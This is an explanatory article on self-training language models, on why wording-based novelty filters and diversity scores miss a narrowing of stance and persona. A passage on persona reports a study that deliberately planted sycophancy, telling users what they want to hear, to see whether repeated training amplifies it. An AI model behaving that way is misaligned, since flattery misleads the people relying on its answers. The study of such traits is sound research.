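# Lexical novelty filters and the hidden narrowing of values and persona in self-trained language models

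## What is self-training, and what could narrow unseen?

Self-training means training a language model on text written by that model or an earlier version of it. Such text is usually called synthetic data. Developers use it because human-written examples are expensive and slow to collect, while a model can generate tens of thousands on request. Models tend to repeat themselves, so many pipelines include a filter that removes a new item when its wording is too close to that of an item already in the collection. This protects lexical diversity, the variety of words and phrases, but not necessarily the variety of opinions, moral outlooks and tones.

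Suppose a developer asks a model a thousand times whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. One answer opens with a bus stuck in traffic, another with asthma rates, another with the cost of repairing a bridge. No two answers share more than a few words in a row, so a check on wording would pass them all. But sorting them by the side they take would show that all thousand favour the charge. If the developer then trains the next version of the model on these answers, that version will learn from a thousand differently worded arguments for the same side.

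Real models show a milder form of this. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined 212 political issues with a thousand request templates drawn from real users' prompts, and sorted the replies by the side they took. Each of the eight models, all from late 2024 or earlier, gave the same stance in at least half of its replies on more than 70% of the issues. That is well short of unanimity, and the dominant stance was often neutral. The study tested the models as their developers released them, so it describes the starting point for a self-training loop but not the loop's effects.

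### One round of the loop

*Self-Instruct* (2023), a method for teaching a model to follow instructions, builds such a dataset from 175 seed tasks that the researchers and their colleagues wrote by hand. The researchers showed the language model GPT-3 eight instructions at a time and had it write new ones, then inputs and answers to go with them. A lexical novelty filter rejected any new instruction whose wording overlapped too much with one already in the pool, and simpler rules removed broken or unusable items. The remaining tasks joined the pool and served as examples in later prompts. When the pool reached about 52,000 instructions, the researchers trained the original GPT-3 on it.

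One round consists of generating, filtering and training. *Self-Instruct* repeated the generating step many times but trained the model only once, so it completed a single round. In a second round, the newly trained model would generate the next dataset, which would then reflect its habits. Nobody in this process has to decide which side the answers should take on a question like the driver charge. The seed tasks may not cover the subject at all, which leaves the answers to whatever the model tends to write.

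None of this makes self-training harmful in itself. GPT-3 became far better at following instructions after one round of self-training. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on their own unprompted text, without checking its quality. A Qwen model improved at reasoning, mathematics and code, although some gains faded with longer training. A Llama model of similar size improved much less.

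Researchers have studied the risk of training over many rounds under the name model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, defined it as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In the early stage, a model loses the rare content in the tails of the original distribution. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original and often varies much less. They attribute collapse mostly to sampling, because a finite batch of text will miss some rare content by chance, and a model that never sees that content cannot pass it on. Later work predicts collapse only under certain conditions. As Le (2026) sums it up in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, every successful remedy draws on something other than the model's own output,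 such as newly written human text or a check against the facts.

Unpopular opinions are also rare content, so the argument about sampling should apply to them. But Shumailov and colleagues tested how well their language models predicted human text, and a model can get worse at that without changing its opinions, or vice versa.

### Three choices that decide what a loop does

Experiments called self-training can have little in common, and much of the disagreement between published results comes from three decisions about the set-up.

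Self-training loops differ in where each round starts. In a restart design, every round trains a fresh copy of the original model, and only the new text passes from one round to the next. Liu and Han (2026) built their loops this way in *Break Step*. In a continuing design, each round starts from the previous round's weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts). A restart discards every change that did not show up in the written examples and restores the original model's knowledge and tendencies. Le describes those original weights as a reserve outside the chain of copying. A continuing model keeps its earlier changes, good and bad, and builds on them. The choice affects character as well as knowledge. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) saw traits grow stronger reliably only in a continuing design.

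The developer also has to decide what to do with the human-written text. The developer can replace it with synthetic text, so that from the second round on the model trains only on model output, or keep it and add each new synthetic batch to the existing data. If the human text is kept, its share still falls with every round. When each batch is as large as the original human text, that text makes up half the data after one round and a tenth after nine. Le also studies a middle option, in which every round includes a fixed share of fresh human text.

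Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that errors kept climbing when synthetic text replaced the old data, but that adding synthetic text to the old data avoided collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concluded that mixing the two still does damage unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing. These results conflict less than they appear to, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues were asking whether error grows without limit over repeated rounds. Error can stay bounded and still remain higher than it would be without the synthetic text.

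Full replacement is more realistic at some stages of training than at others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that it poorly matches how leading laboratories assemble data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from web-scale text. That seems right for pretraining, but it is less reassuring for the later, much smaller datasets that teach a model how to behave. Those can consist almost entirely of model output, as the 52,000 instructions generated from 175 seeds did.

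The remaining decision is how the model learns from the text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate examples by adjusting its weights to make every example response more probable given its prompt. If seven in ten examples favour the driver charge, the model moves towards favouring it about seven times in ten.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a penalty for straying far from a reference copy of the model. The model learns from the contrast between the two responses. If both favour the charge and differ only in clarity, the model learns to write more clearly but learns little about road pricing. If the preferred response favours the charge and the rejected one opposes it, the pair pushes the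 model towards support, with no natural stopping point at seven in ten.

A person, another model or a fixed rule has to pick the preferred response. For their self-training version, Roe and colleagues used a rule that always treated the newest model's answers as preferred and the original model's answers as rejected. Each round therefore pushed the model further from the original. Imitation has no such built-in direction, because the model is only trained to match the latest batch of text.

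The table shows where some of the main studies stand on each choice.

| Study | Start of each round | Human text | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Restart | Replacement, or a tenth retained | Imitation |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | A new, untrained model | Replacement compared with addition | Imitation |
| Le | Restart compared with continuing | Varying share of fresh text | Imitation |
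| Liu and Han | Restart | Replacement | Imitation |
| Roe and colleagues | Restart for SFT; both designs for DPO | None | SFT and DPO |

Preference training appears in one row only. Conclusions about collapse that rest on the other four may not carry over to it.

### Stance, value and persona

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between two things that the word "opinion" can mean, a stance and a value. A stance is the explicit position that one response takes on a contested matter (support, neutral or oppose). A value is the underlying position that the stances reveal. Values can't be observed directly, so the paper estimates them by averaging the stances in many responses to many questions on the same topic.

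Their standard example is the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Answering it requires a judgement, whereas answering a question about the current immigration rate requires only a figure and reveals nothing about values. They score each response's stance on the topic, not on the sentence in the prompt, so a yes to closing the gates counts as opposing immigration, and they can tally it with responses to differently worded questions on the same topic.

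A stance distribution is the share of support, neutral and oppose stances among many responses. In the imaginary collection about the driver charge, it is 100% support. Here, "value" means a regularity in what a model writes and does not imply that the model cares about anything.

Uniform stances are sometimes desirable. Röttger and colleagues point out that people would want a model to be consistently negative about some of their issues, such as racism and domestic violence, however the request is phrased. Most of their 212 issues have no such consensus, and a consistent lean on those is harder to defend.

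Persona is the tone, style and dispositions that a model keeps from one conversation to the next. Roe and colleagues deliberately gave models several personas so they could follow these through repeated training. The personas included a mystical, gushing manner they called bliss, a superstitious optimism, and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They also planted beliefs, such as a low view of human nature. Persona and stance can change separately. A model's answers on the driver charge may stay evenly split while all of them take on the same gushing warmth.

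### Where variety sits

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intra-model repetition, where one model keeps giving similar responses, from inter-model homogeneity, where different models give similar responses. Either can occur without the other. If ten models each answer a question the same way every time, five in favour and five against, each model repeats itself but the group still produces both answers. If each of the ten instead splits its answers evenly, asking any one of them repeatedly produces both answers, and switching to another model adds nothing new.

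They report both, and they find the second even among models from different companies. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same prompt will look somewhat alike, which explains much of the measured similarity, though not all of it. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoids this problem by asking for single words. Across 105 models, 95% of the answers to a request to name a tree were "oak". Different models therefore do converge, at least on small questions with many good answers. This matters for self-training because a developer cannot count on a second model to supply the views that the first one lacks.

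Variety across rounds is the third kind, and the only one that bears directly on whether self-training narrows a model. Measuring it requires comparing the same model's answers before the loop and after each round, because a model that is one-sided at a single moment may have been one-sided from the start. Even a decline from round to round needs careful interpretation. Liu and Han traced some very fast losses of wording variety to software that reused the same random numbers in every round. Without that fault, most of their models lost wording variety only slowly.

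### A shift is not a loss of spread

Suppose the original model's answers on the driver charge are 50% in support, 20% neutral and 30% opposed, and after some rounds of self-training the split is 30, 20 and 50. The average view has gone from mildly favourable to mildly hostile, but the answers are exactly as varied as before. Another model might begin at 40, 20 and 40 and end with every answer neutral. Its average would be unchanged even though all the variety had gone. A study that tracked only the average would detect the first change but miss the second.

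Research on model collapse suffers from the same confusion. In a 2025 survey, Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse, some about growing error and some about shrinking variety, and showed how easy it is to mistake one for another. They illustrate this with a proof by Shumailov and colleagues about bell curves. Suppose you fit a bell curve to a set of numbers, draw a new set of the same size from the curve, fit a new curve to that set, and keep repeating the process. Over many repetitions, the curve narrows towards a spike while its centre wanders at random. The expected distance between the latest curve and the original grows without limit because of the wandering centre rather than the narrowing.

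Amplification is a shift in which a tendency becomes stronger in the trained model than it was in the training data, or stronger from one round to the next. Hidden narrowing is a loss of spread, in stance or persona, that measures of wording don't detect. A large enough shift also removes spread. If support for the driver charge keeps growing, the share of neutral and opposing answers shrinks, and at 100% support no spread in stance remains. A thousand answers on one side could therefore result from a long shift, from a range of views narrowing to the most common one, or from how the model already wrote before the first round. The final collection looks the same in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires the stance distributions from earlier rounds.

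## What does a lexical novelty filter measure, and what does it miss?

Developers use lexical novelty filters to avoid paying to train on near copies and to stop a model from memorising repeated passages. The filters score texts by the words they share, which is a poor guide to whether a new text adds a new opinion, because one extra word can reverse the meaning of a request and a complete rewrite can preserve it.

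### Screening instructions but not answers

Each of the 175 seed tasks in *Self-Instruct* consists of one instruction and one worked example. The pool grows by repeating four steps:

1. The program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two written earlier by the model, and shows them to GPT-3, which adds new ones.
2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers, such as labelling a review positive or negative.
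3. GPT-3 writes examples of the task, each with an output and, where the task needs one, an input.
4. Filters remove unsuitable items. A new instruction joins the pool only if its ROUGE-L score with every existing instruction is below 0.7. Simpler rules drop instructions that mention things like images or graphs, along with examples that are malformed or exact copies.

The 0.7 test applies only to instructions, and no rule compares the wording of answers except to remove exact copies. The ROUGE-L test would therefore give the same result for two datasets with identical instructions, even if every answer about the driver charge were favourable in one and the answers were evenly split in the other. Many flawed answers also passed the filters. When one of the researchers checked 200 finished examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and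 acceptable.

One of the simpler rules discards examples of the same task that have the same input but different outputs. This makes sense for arithmetic, where at least one answer must be wrong, but on a contested question it would discard conflicting opinions as if they were errors. The effect on this dataset was probably small, because the dataset has only about 1.6 examples per instruction.

The researchers found a narrow set of answers in nonpolitical classification tasks. When GPT-3 wrote the input first for a task such as detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences, so the sentences differed but the correct label was nearly always the same. A filter on instructions could not have caught this. For classification tasks, the researchers instead had GPT-3 list the possible labels first and then write an input for each. The paper's limitations section still reports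 difficulty producing balanced labels and warns that the procedure could amplify social biases.

The instruction filter sets a strict limit on similar wording. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) report in *SEDI-INSTRUCT* that collecting 10,000 instructions this way requires generating about 24,000, so the filter discards roughly 58%. It discards more as the pool grows, since each new instruction has more existing ones it might resemble too closely. Raising the threshold to 0.85 cut the discarded share to about 20%.

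### How ROUGE-L scores two sentences

Researchers first used ROUGE-L to compare machine-written summaries with human ones. It depends on the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both in the same order, with other words allowed in between. If that list has L words and the texts have m and n words, the list covers L/m of one text and L/n of the other. The harmonic mean of those two shares gives the usual form of the score:

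ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0.

Suppose the pool already contains "Explain why the death penalty should be abolished", which has eight words, and the model writes "Explain why the death penalty should not be abolished", which has nine. All eight words of the first request appear in the same order in the second, so the score is 2 × 8 / (8 + 9) = 16/17, or 0.94. The filter rejects the second request because its score is above 0.7, even though it asks for the opposing view.

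Next the model writes "Set out the case against capital punishment". This request has seven words and shares only "the" with the eight-word abolition request. Its score is 2 × 1 / (8 + 7) = 2/15, or 0.13, so the filter keeps the new request, although it asks for the same view as the one already in the pool.

No threshold fixes both mistakes. The looser setting of 0.85 that Kim and colleagues chose would still reject the request to defend the death penalty. A threshold above 0.94 would admit it, along with many trivial rewordings. Rejecting the request about capital punishment would require a threshold so low that sharing a single word like "the" could count as repetition.

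The problem gets worse as sentences get longer. Adding "not" to a sentence of n words gives a score of 2n / (2n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows. Instructions in the *Self-Instruct* dataset average about 16 words, so one added word gives a score of 0.97. To get below 0.7 by replacing words one for one, the model has to change at least five of the 16, and any five are enough, whether or not the meaning changes.

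Which request the filter removes depends on the order in which they enter the pool. If the request to keep the death penalty had entered first, the filter would have removed the abolition request instead. BLEU, a related overlap score used to penalize repetition in self-play training, also doesn't account for meaning.

### Jaccard overlap and MinHash

For large collections, developers usually split each text into short, overlapping sequences of a fixed length, called n-grams or shingles, and compare the sets of sequences instead of whole sentences. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct sequences found in both, divided by the number found in either.

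The result depends heavily on the size of the sequences. The abolition request contains six three-word sequences and its negation contains seven. They share four of the nine distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.44. Counting single words instead gives 8/9, or 0.89, and counting three-character sequences (spaces included) gives 46/52, or 0.88. At a threshold of 0.85, a filter would treat the two opposing requests as duplicates if it used single words or three-character sequences, but would keep both if it used three-word sequences. The reworded request about capital punishment shares no three-word sequence with the abolition request, so it scores 0 and passes.

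A million texts make about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare directly, so MinHash compares short signatures of the texts instead. A hash function assigns every sequence a random-looking number, and the program stores only the smallest number from each text. The probability that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with a hundred hash functions gives each text a signature of a hundred numbers, and the share of positions where two signatures match estimates the similarity of the texts.

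Locality-sensitive hashing then divides each signature into bands and selects for comparison only pairs of texts whose signatures match in at least one entire band. With 20 bands of five numbers each, a pair with a similarity of 0.85 is almost always selected, and a pair with a similarity of 0.44 is selected about 30% of the time.

*FOLD* (2026), a method for deduplicating collections that keep growing, names DataTrove, Data-Juicer and NeMo-Curator among the data tools that use techniques of this kind. It describes their target as syntactic near-duplicates and treats duplicates in meaning as a separate problem. *TuneAhead* (2026), which uses features of a dataset to predict how well fine-tuning will go, is less careful about this distinction. One of its features is the share of all pairs of examples whose Jaccard similarity reaches a threshold such as 0.9, and it says that MinHash can find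 "semantic near-copies". MinHash finds examples with nearly the same wording, which often have the same meaning too, but it doesn't measure meaning.

### What recent pipelines use

ROUGE-L is still used, but large pipelines now rely on MinHash, embeddings, or both. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a typical pipeline for pretraining data. The pipeline first removes exact copies, then uses MinHash on sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) to find likely near copies, and checks most of those by edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. Adding "not" counts as a single insertion, though it can reverse a sentence's meaning. When two documents match, the pipeline drops the one that ranks lower on source priority and quality, so which version is kept depends largely on the developer's idea of quality rather than the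 order of arrival.

A low duplicate count is weak evidence of variety. *QVAC Genesis III* (Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that MinHash identified only 1,729 near-duplicates among 159.6 million synthetic documents on science and technology, and cites this as confirmation of "highly diverse content". But the test compared sequences of 60 tokens, so a document that changed a word every 50 tokens would share no sequence with its source. One model wrote all the explanations, and the test could not show whether they follow the same line of reasoning. Variety of vocabulary is also a poor guide to a dataset's worth. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found weak negative correlations (−0.27 and −0.30) between two measures of it and the performance of models trained on the data.

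Wording filters still catch a lot of repetition. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) found that nearly 80% of a generated medical collection was redundant. In a sample of 76,400 pieces of text, exact matching marked 57.8% as unique, and MinHash at a threshold of 0.85 lowered that only to 56.3%. The paper concludes that the model mostly repeated itself word for word instead of paraphrasing. The evidence for word-for-word repetition is convincing, but it doesn't show that paraphrasing was less common, because both tests would have counted a thorough paraphrase as unique.

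*CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) offers a choice of filters for the smaller datasets used after pretraining. Its MinHash filter compares three-character sequences, with a default threshold of 0.85. Its check for exact copies joins the instruction to the output, so it takes the answer into account, unlike the ROUGE-L test in *Self-Instruct*. Joining the two would also help a near-duplicate filter keep opposing requests, since long answers for and against abolition would probably differ in most of the wording. But two differently worded answers for abolition would pass just as easily.

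Their library can also compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text, and texts with related content get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Distances between embeddings are also used to score the variety of a whole dataset. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, chose embeddings because MinHash can remove prompts that share a template but differ in meaning. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of models that score other models' responses, grouped prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.70 or more and kept one from each group.

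*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, applied an embedding filter to responses as well as prompts. Removing the most similar 10% to 20% of the data did not harm the model's core capabilities. That is a good reason to remove redundant programming exercises, but capability tests would not detect the loss of a minority opinion.

Some pipelines use embeddings only to flag possible duplicates. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) flagged pairs of tasks with a cosine similarity above 0.90 and had a language model judge whether they were the same, since two sorting problems can look alike but have different constraints. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to present several viewpoints on a question, did the same for explanations of viewpoints, with a threshold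 of 0.65.

| Source | Text compared | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| *Self-Instruct* | Instructions | ROUGE-L of 0.7 or more |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Pretraining documents | MinHash on token sequences, then usually edit distance |
| Vitabile and colleagues | Synthetic documents | MinHash on 60-token sequences |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Fields chosen by type of task | MinHash on three-character sequences, with optional embeddings |
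| *RMGAP* | Prompts | Exact match, then embeddings |
| *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* | Instructions | Embeddings, then a model's judgement |
| *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* | Explanations of viewpoints | Embeddings, then a model's judgement |

### Do embedding filters escape the problem?

Embeddings should place "capital punishment" and "the death penalty" close together, but they are much less reliable at separating a claim from its denial. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) compared "Global warming is real" with several related sentences, using a strong embedding model called MPNet. The contradictory sentence "Global warming is a hoax" had a similarity score of 0.81, higher than the 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real", which agrees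 with the original.

Truong and colleagues attribute this to the way embedding models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, since opposites appear in similar contexts. For example, "fair" and "unfair" appear in the same policy debates, next to the same nouns. Further training on negated and hedged sentences changed the scores to 0.39 for the hoax sentence and 0.85 for the one expressing no doubt. It also lowered the model's average on general tests from 58.8 to 57.1 and its score on retrieving relevant documents from 43.1 to 35.8.

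*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audits software that makes decisions by comparing cosine similarity with a fixed threshold. One of the tools tested, a redundancy filter with a default threshold of 0.95, dropped the document that disagreed between 20% and 90% of the time. In another part of the audit, changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in a clinical trial instruction left the two versions with a similarity of 0.96, so a filter with a 0.95 threshold would treat the new version as redundant.

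Frias argues that this follows from how people write. Reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes a change of one or two words, while restating it in fresh language changes nearly every word. In the audit's texts, natural reversals had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful rewrites had about 0.06. Any score that rises with word overlap will therefore tend to rank the reversal as the closer match.

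Embeddings do carry some information about disagreement. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine configurations ranked the paraphrase as closer 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This information is hard to use in a filter with one fixed threshold, because the best threshold shifted by between 0.11 and 0.56 depending on whether the texts shared many words or few. The audit used only ten pairs of texts in each condition and a single annotator, so the exact rates are uncertain.

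Larger embedding models have the same weakness. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested whether models could find arguments that support or attack a given claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side, even though the request named the side. Fine-tuning cut this to 2%. But on a separate set of arguments, the share with the right stance and the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%, and a more balanced mix of training examples only partly reversed this increase. Retrieval is a different task from deduplication, but both depend on whether similarity reflects stance, and without special training it mostly reflects topic.

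Having a language model check the flagged pairs is more promising, because a capable model can distinguish a request to abolish the death penalty from a request to keep it. But the model checks only the pairs that the embeddings flag, so it misses paraphrases that fall below the similarity threshold. Even a filter that identified every duplicate correctly would remove only duplicates, so it would keep all of a thousand distinct arguments for the driver charge.

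### What filtering does to the balance of opinion

Suppose a model writes requests or answers on a question with two sides, and a share p of them take the majority side. The filter accepts majority items at rate a and minority items at rate b. Out of every N items it keeps Npa from the majority and N(1 − p)b from the minority, so the majority's share of what remains is:

kept share = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

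If a filter keeps a fraction a of the majority items and a fraction b of the minority items, it multiplies the ratio of majority to minority items by a/b. Because only a/b affects the balance, a filter can discard most of a dataset without changing the split of opinion, or discard little and change it noticeably.

| Majority share before | Rate for majority (a) | Rate for minority (b) | Majority share after |
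|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 |

A filter that removes majority and minority answers at equal rates hides narrowing. If the majority share rises from 50% in one round to 70% in the next, it stays at 70% after filtering, but removing near copies makes the dataset look more varied on any measure of wording. Equal rates are expected when the instruction is neutral and the filter ignores answers. In *Self-Instruct*, whether the filter keeps "Should cities charge drivers to enter the centre?" doesn't depend on which side the answer takes.

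A filter can reject an opposing request, as in the death penalty example, without reducing the minority view's overall share. Suppose there are many sentence templates, each of which can express either view by adding or removing a "not", and 70% of the requests in every template favour abolition. If the filter keeps only the first request to arrive from each template, that request favours abolition 70% of the time, so the overall share stays at 70%. However, the dataset loses its matched pairs, in which nearly the same words lead to opposite answers.

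The filter rejects the two sides at unequal rates when one has a head start or fewer phrasings. For example, the majority has a head start if the seed tasks, or text kept from an earlier round, already include its version of each template. The filter then rejects the minority versions as they arrive, which makes the narrowing worse.

Suppose a model writes 700 majority requests and 300 minority ones, each side has 200 equally likely phrasings of its own, and the filter keeps one request per phrasing. On average it keeps about 194 majority requests and 155 minority ones. The filter reduces narrowing in this case, cutting the majority's share from 70% to 56%, because more of the larger group's requests are repeats. If the minority view has only 50 phrasings, as might happen if the model knows just a few stock ways to express it, the filter keeps about 50 minority requests and the majority's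 share rises to 80%. If both sides had unlimited phrasings, there would be almost no repeats and the share would stay near 70%.

Small differences in acceptance can also compound. If each new model exactly reproduced the shares in the kept data, and acceptance rates stayed at 0.8 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority, a 70% majority would reach 91% after three rounds. The majority's rate would probably fall as it grew, because more of its outputs would repeat one another's phrasing.

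There is evidence from images that deduplication can change the balance between groups. Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, studied SemDeDup, which groups images by their embeddings, treats very similar ones within a group as duplicates, and keeps one of each set. They used it to halve a collection of about 400 million captioned images and trained a model on what was left. Average performance hardly changed. Differences in accuracy between images of men and women grew, while differences by skin tone and age grew in some cases and shrank in others. When they changed SemDeDup's rule for choosing which duplicate to keep so that it favoured under-represented groups, it kept more images of minorities. The mixed results fit the formula, in which the direction of the change depends on which group loses more, although the study tested images of people rather than opinions.

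Checking items one at a time gives a developer little control over the mix. In *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, Jiao and Xiong (2026) assembled groups of synthetic examples with nearly identical average individual scores but different compositions. The groups varied widely in how much they helped a model trained on each whole group. Jiao and Xiong measured usefulness for training, not balance of opinion, but a novelty filter has the same limitation. It compares each new text with individual texts in the pool and doesn't count how many already take the same side.

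## How is variety of meaning measured?

A novelty filter compares one new text with the texts already kept. To find out whether a model's output has narrowed, researchers need to score whole collections of texts and compare the scores from round to round. The simplest scores are based on word counts. Others are based on comparisons of embeddings or on a model's judgement of what the texts claim.

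### Counting words and phrases

Four wording measures recur in the research on self-training.

| Measure | Computation | Effect of longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Different words divided by total words | Falls, because common words recur |
| Distinct-n | Different n-word sequences divided by total n-word sequences | Falls, though more slowly for longer sequences |
| EAD (expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams) | Different sequences divided by the number expected from random draws | Falls less, because of a partial correction |
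| Self-BLEU | Average BLEU overlap between each text and the others | Tends to rise, because there are more sequences to match |

The type-token ratio is the same as distinct-1. A high self-BLEU means little variety, so some researchers subtract it from 1 so that a higher score means more variety, as it does for the other measures.

Like ROUGE-L, these four metrics do not measure what a text claims. Two opposing answers about the driver charge, "The charge is fair" and "The charge is unfair", contain five different words out of eight, so their distinct-1 score is 0.63. Two agreeing answers, "The toll is fair" and "A charge seems right", contain eight different words out of eight, so their score is higher, at 1.

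EAD addresses the problem of length. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give the formula as:

EAD = U / (V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^T))

Here U is the number of different sequences, T is the total number of sequences and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different items in T random draws from V equally likely ones. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, 100 draws produce about 95 different words and 1,000 draws produce about 632. Distinct-1 would fall from 0.95 to 0.63 even though the texts are equally random, while EAD would be 1 for both.

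The correction is much smaller with the vocabularies of real models. Karouzos and colleagues take V from the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If V is 100,000, 5,000 random draws should produce about 4,877 different items, so EAD is almost the same as distinct-n. Real writing also repeats words like "the" far more often than random draws would. A model's wording scores can therefore fall between rounds just because its answers get longer, without any real loss of variety. Comparisons are safest between texts of similar length.

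Some studies of synthetic data still use a wording score as their only measure of variety. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built training sets with seven levels of variety and scored them with distinct-5. To lower the variety of one dataset, they replaced some questions with paraphrases of others, which makes it fairly clear that the content narrowed. The score alone would be weaker evidence, because distinct-5 counts a paraphrase as entirely new if it repeats no five-word sequence.

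### The average distance between texts

The most common measure of semantic diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair of texts. It is 0 if all the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if the texts are unrelated on average.

The average distance between answers is easy to compute, but it becomes less sensitive as variety grows. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, show this with collections of equally large, unrelated groups. In a large collection, two such groups give an average distance of about 0.5, four give 0.75 and eight give 0.875. A model that went from eight kinds of answer to four would lose half its variety, but the average distance would fall by only 0.125.

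### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng borrowed their alternative from ecology. Ecologists often describe a habitat by its effective number of species. They first calculate the entropy of the species' shares, −Σ p ln p, which is larger when the shares are more even. They then raise e to the power of the entropy to get the effective number. Ten equally common species have an effective number of 10, but if one of the ten makes up nearly the whole population, the effective number is close to 1.

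Texts don't come sorted into species, and two texts can be partly alike. The Vendi Score therefore starts from similarities:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair among the n texts, and arrange the results in a table K with n rows and n columns. Each text has a similarity of 1 with itself.
2. Divide every entry by n and find the eigenvalues of the resulting table. These are n numbers, λ₁ to λₙ, that describe how much of the collection lies along each of several independent directions. None is negative and they add up to 1, so they can take the place of the species' shares.
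3. Compute the effective number: Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where a zero eigenvalue contributes nothing.

Four outputs are enough to show how the score behaves.

| Four outputs | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Every pair has a similarity of 0.8 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
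| All unrelated | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 1 |

In the third row, the largest eigenvalue is (1 + 3 × 0.8) / 4 = 0.85, and the other three are each (1 − 0.8) / 4 = 0.05. The entropy is about 0.59, and e^0.59 is about 1.8. Four fairly similar texts therefore count as slightly less than two completely different ones.

The score also depends on the number of texts. If every pair still has a similarity of 0.8, the score is 1.8 for four texts, 2.7 for 16 and 4.1 for 100. Comparisons between rounds should therefore use samples of the same size.

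Unlike average distance, the Vendi Score reflects whether features vary independently. Suppose answers about the driver charge differ in tone and in the side they take. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match on both, 0.5 if they match on one and 0 if they match on neither. One model gives a warm and a curt answer for each side. Another gives two warm answers in favour and two curt ones against. The average distance is 0.67 for both models, but the Vendi Score is 2.8 for the first and 2 for the second, because tone and side always go together in the second model's answers.

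Rare views have little effect on the standard score. If 95% of the answers are identical and the other 5% are identical to one another but unrelated to the rest, the score is only 1.22, so losing the minority would lower it by just 0.22. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family based on Rényi entropies, with an adjustable setting called the order. Orders between 0.1 and 0.5 give more weight to rare items, while an infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. At order 0.5, the same collection scores 1.44. A low order suits research on self-training better because early model collapse removes rare content.

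All of these scores depend on the similarity function, and Friedman and Dieng leave that choice to the user. Most researchers choose embeddings, which follow topic more closely than stance. Suppose four answers split evenly on the driver charge but discuss the same traffic figures, and every pair has a similarity of 0.8. Their Vendi Score is 1.8. Four answers that all favour the charge, but for different reasons (traffic, asthma, bridges and buses), might have similarities of only 0.5. Their score would be 2.9, so the unanimous answers would look much more varied than the divided ones.

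Karouzos and colleagues warn that a model could score high on measures like these while losing whole viewpoints, or score low while keeping the stances that matter most. They also point out that their Vendi Score and their average distance use the same embeddings, so agreement between the two is expected and isn't independent confirmation.

### Entailment and contradiction

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. "The charge is fair" contradicts "The charge is unfair", even though the two share most of their words. An NLI model gives a probability for each of the three relations, so it is better suited than an embedding to detecting disagreement.

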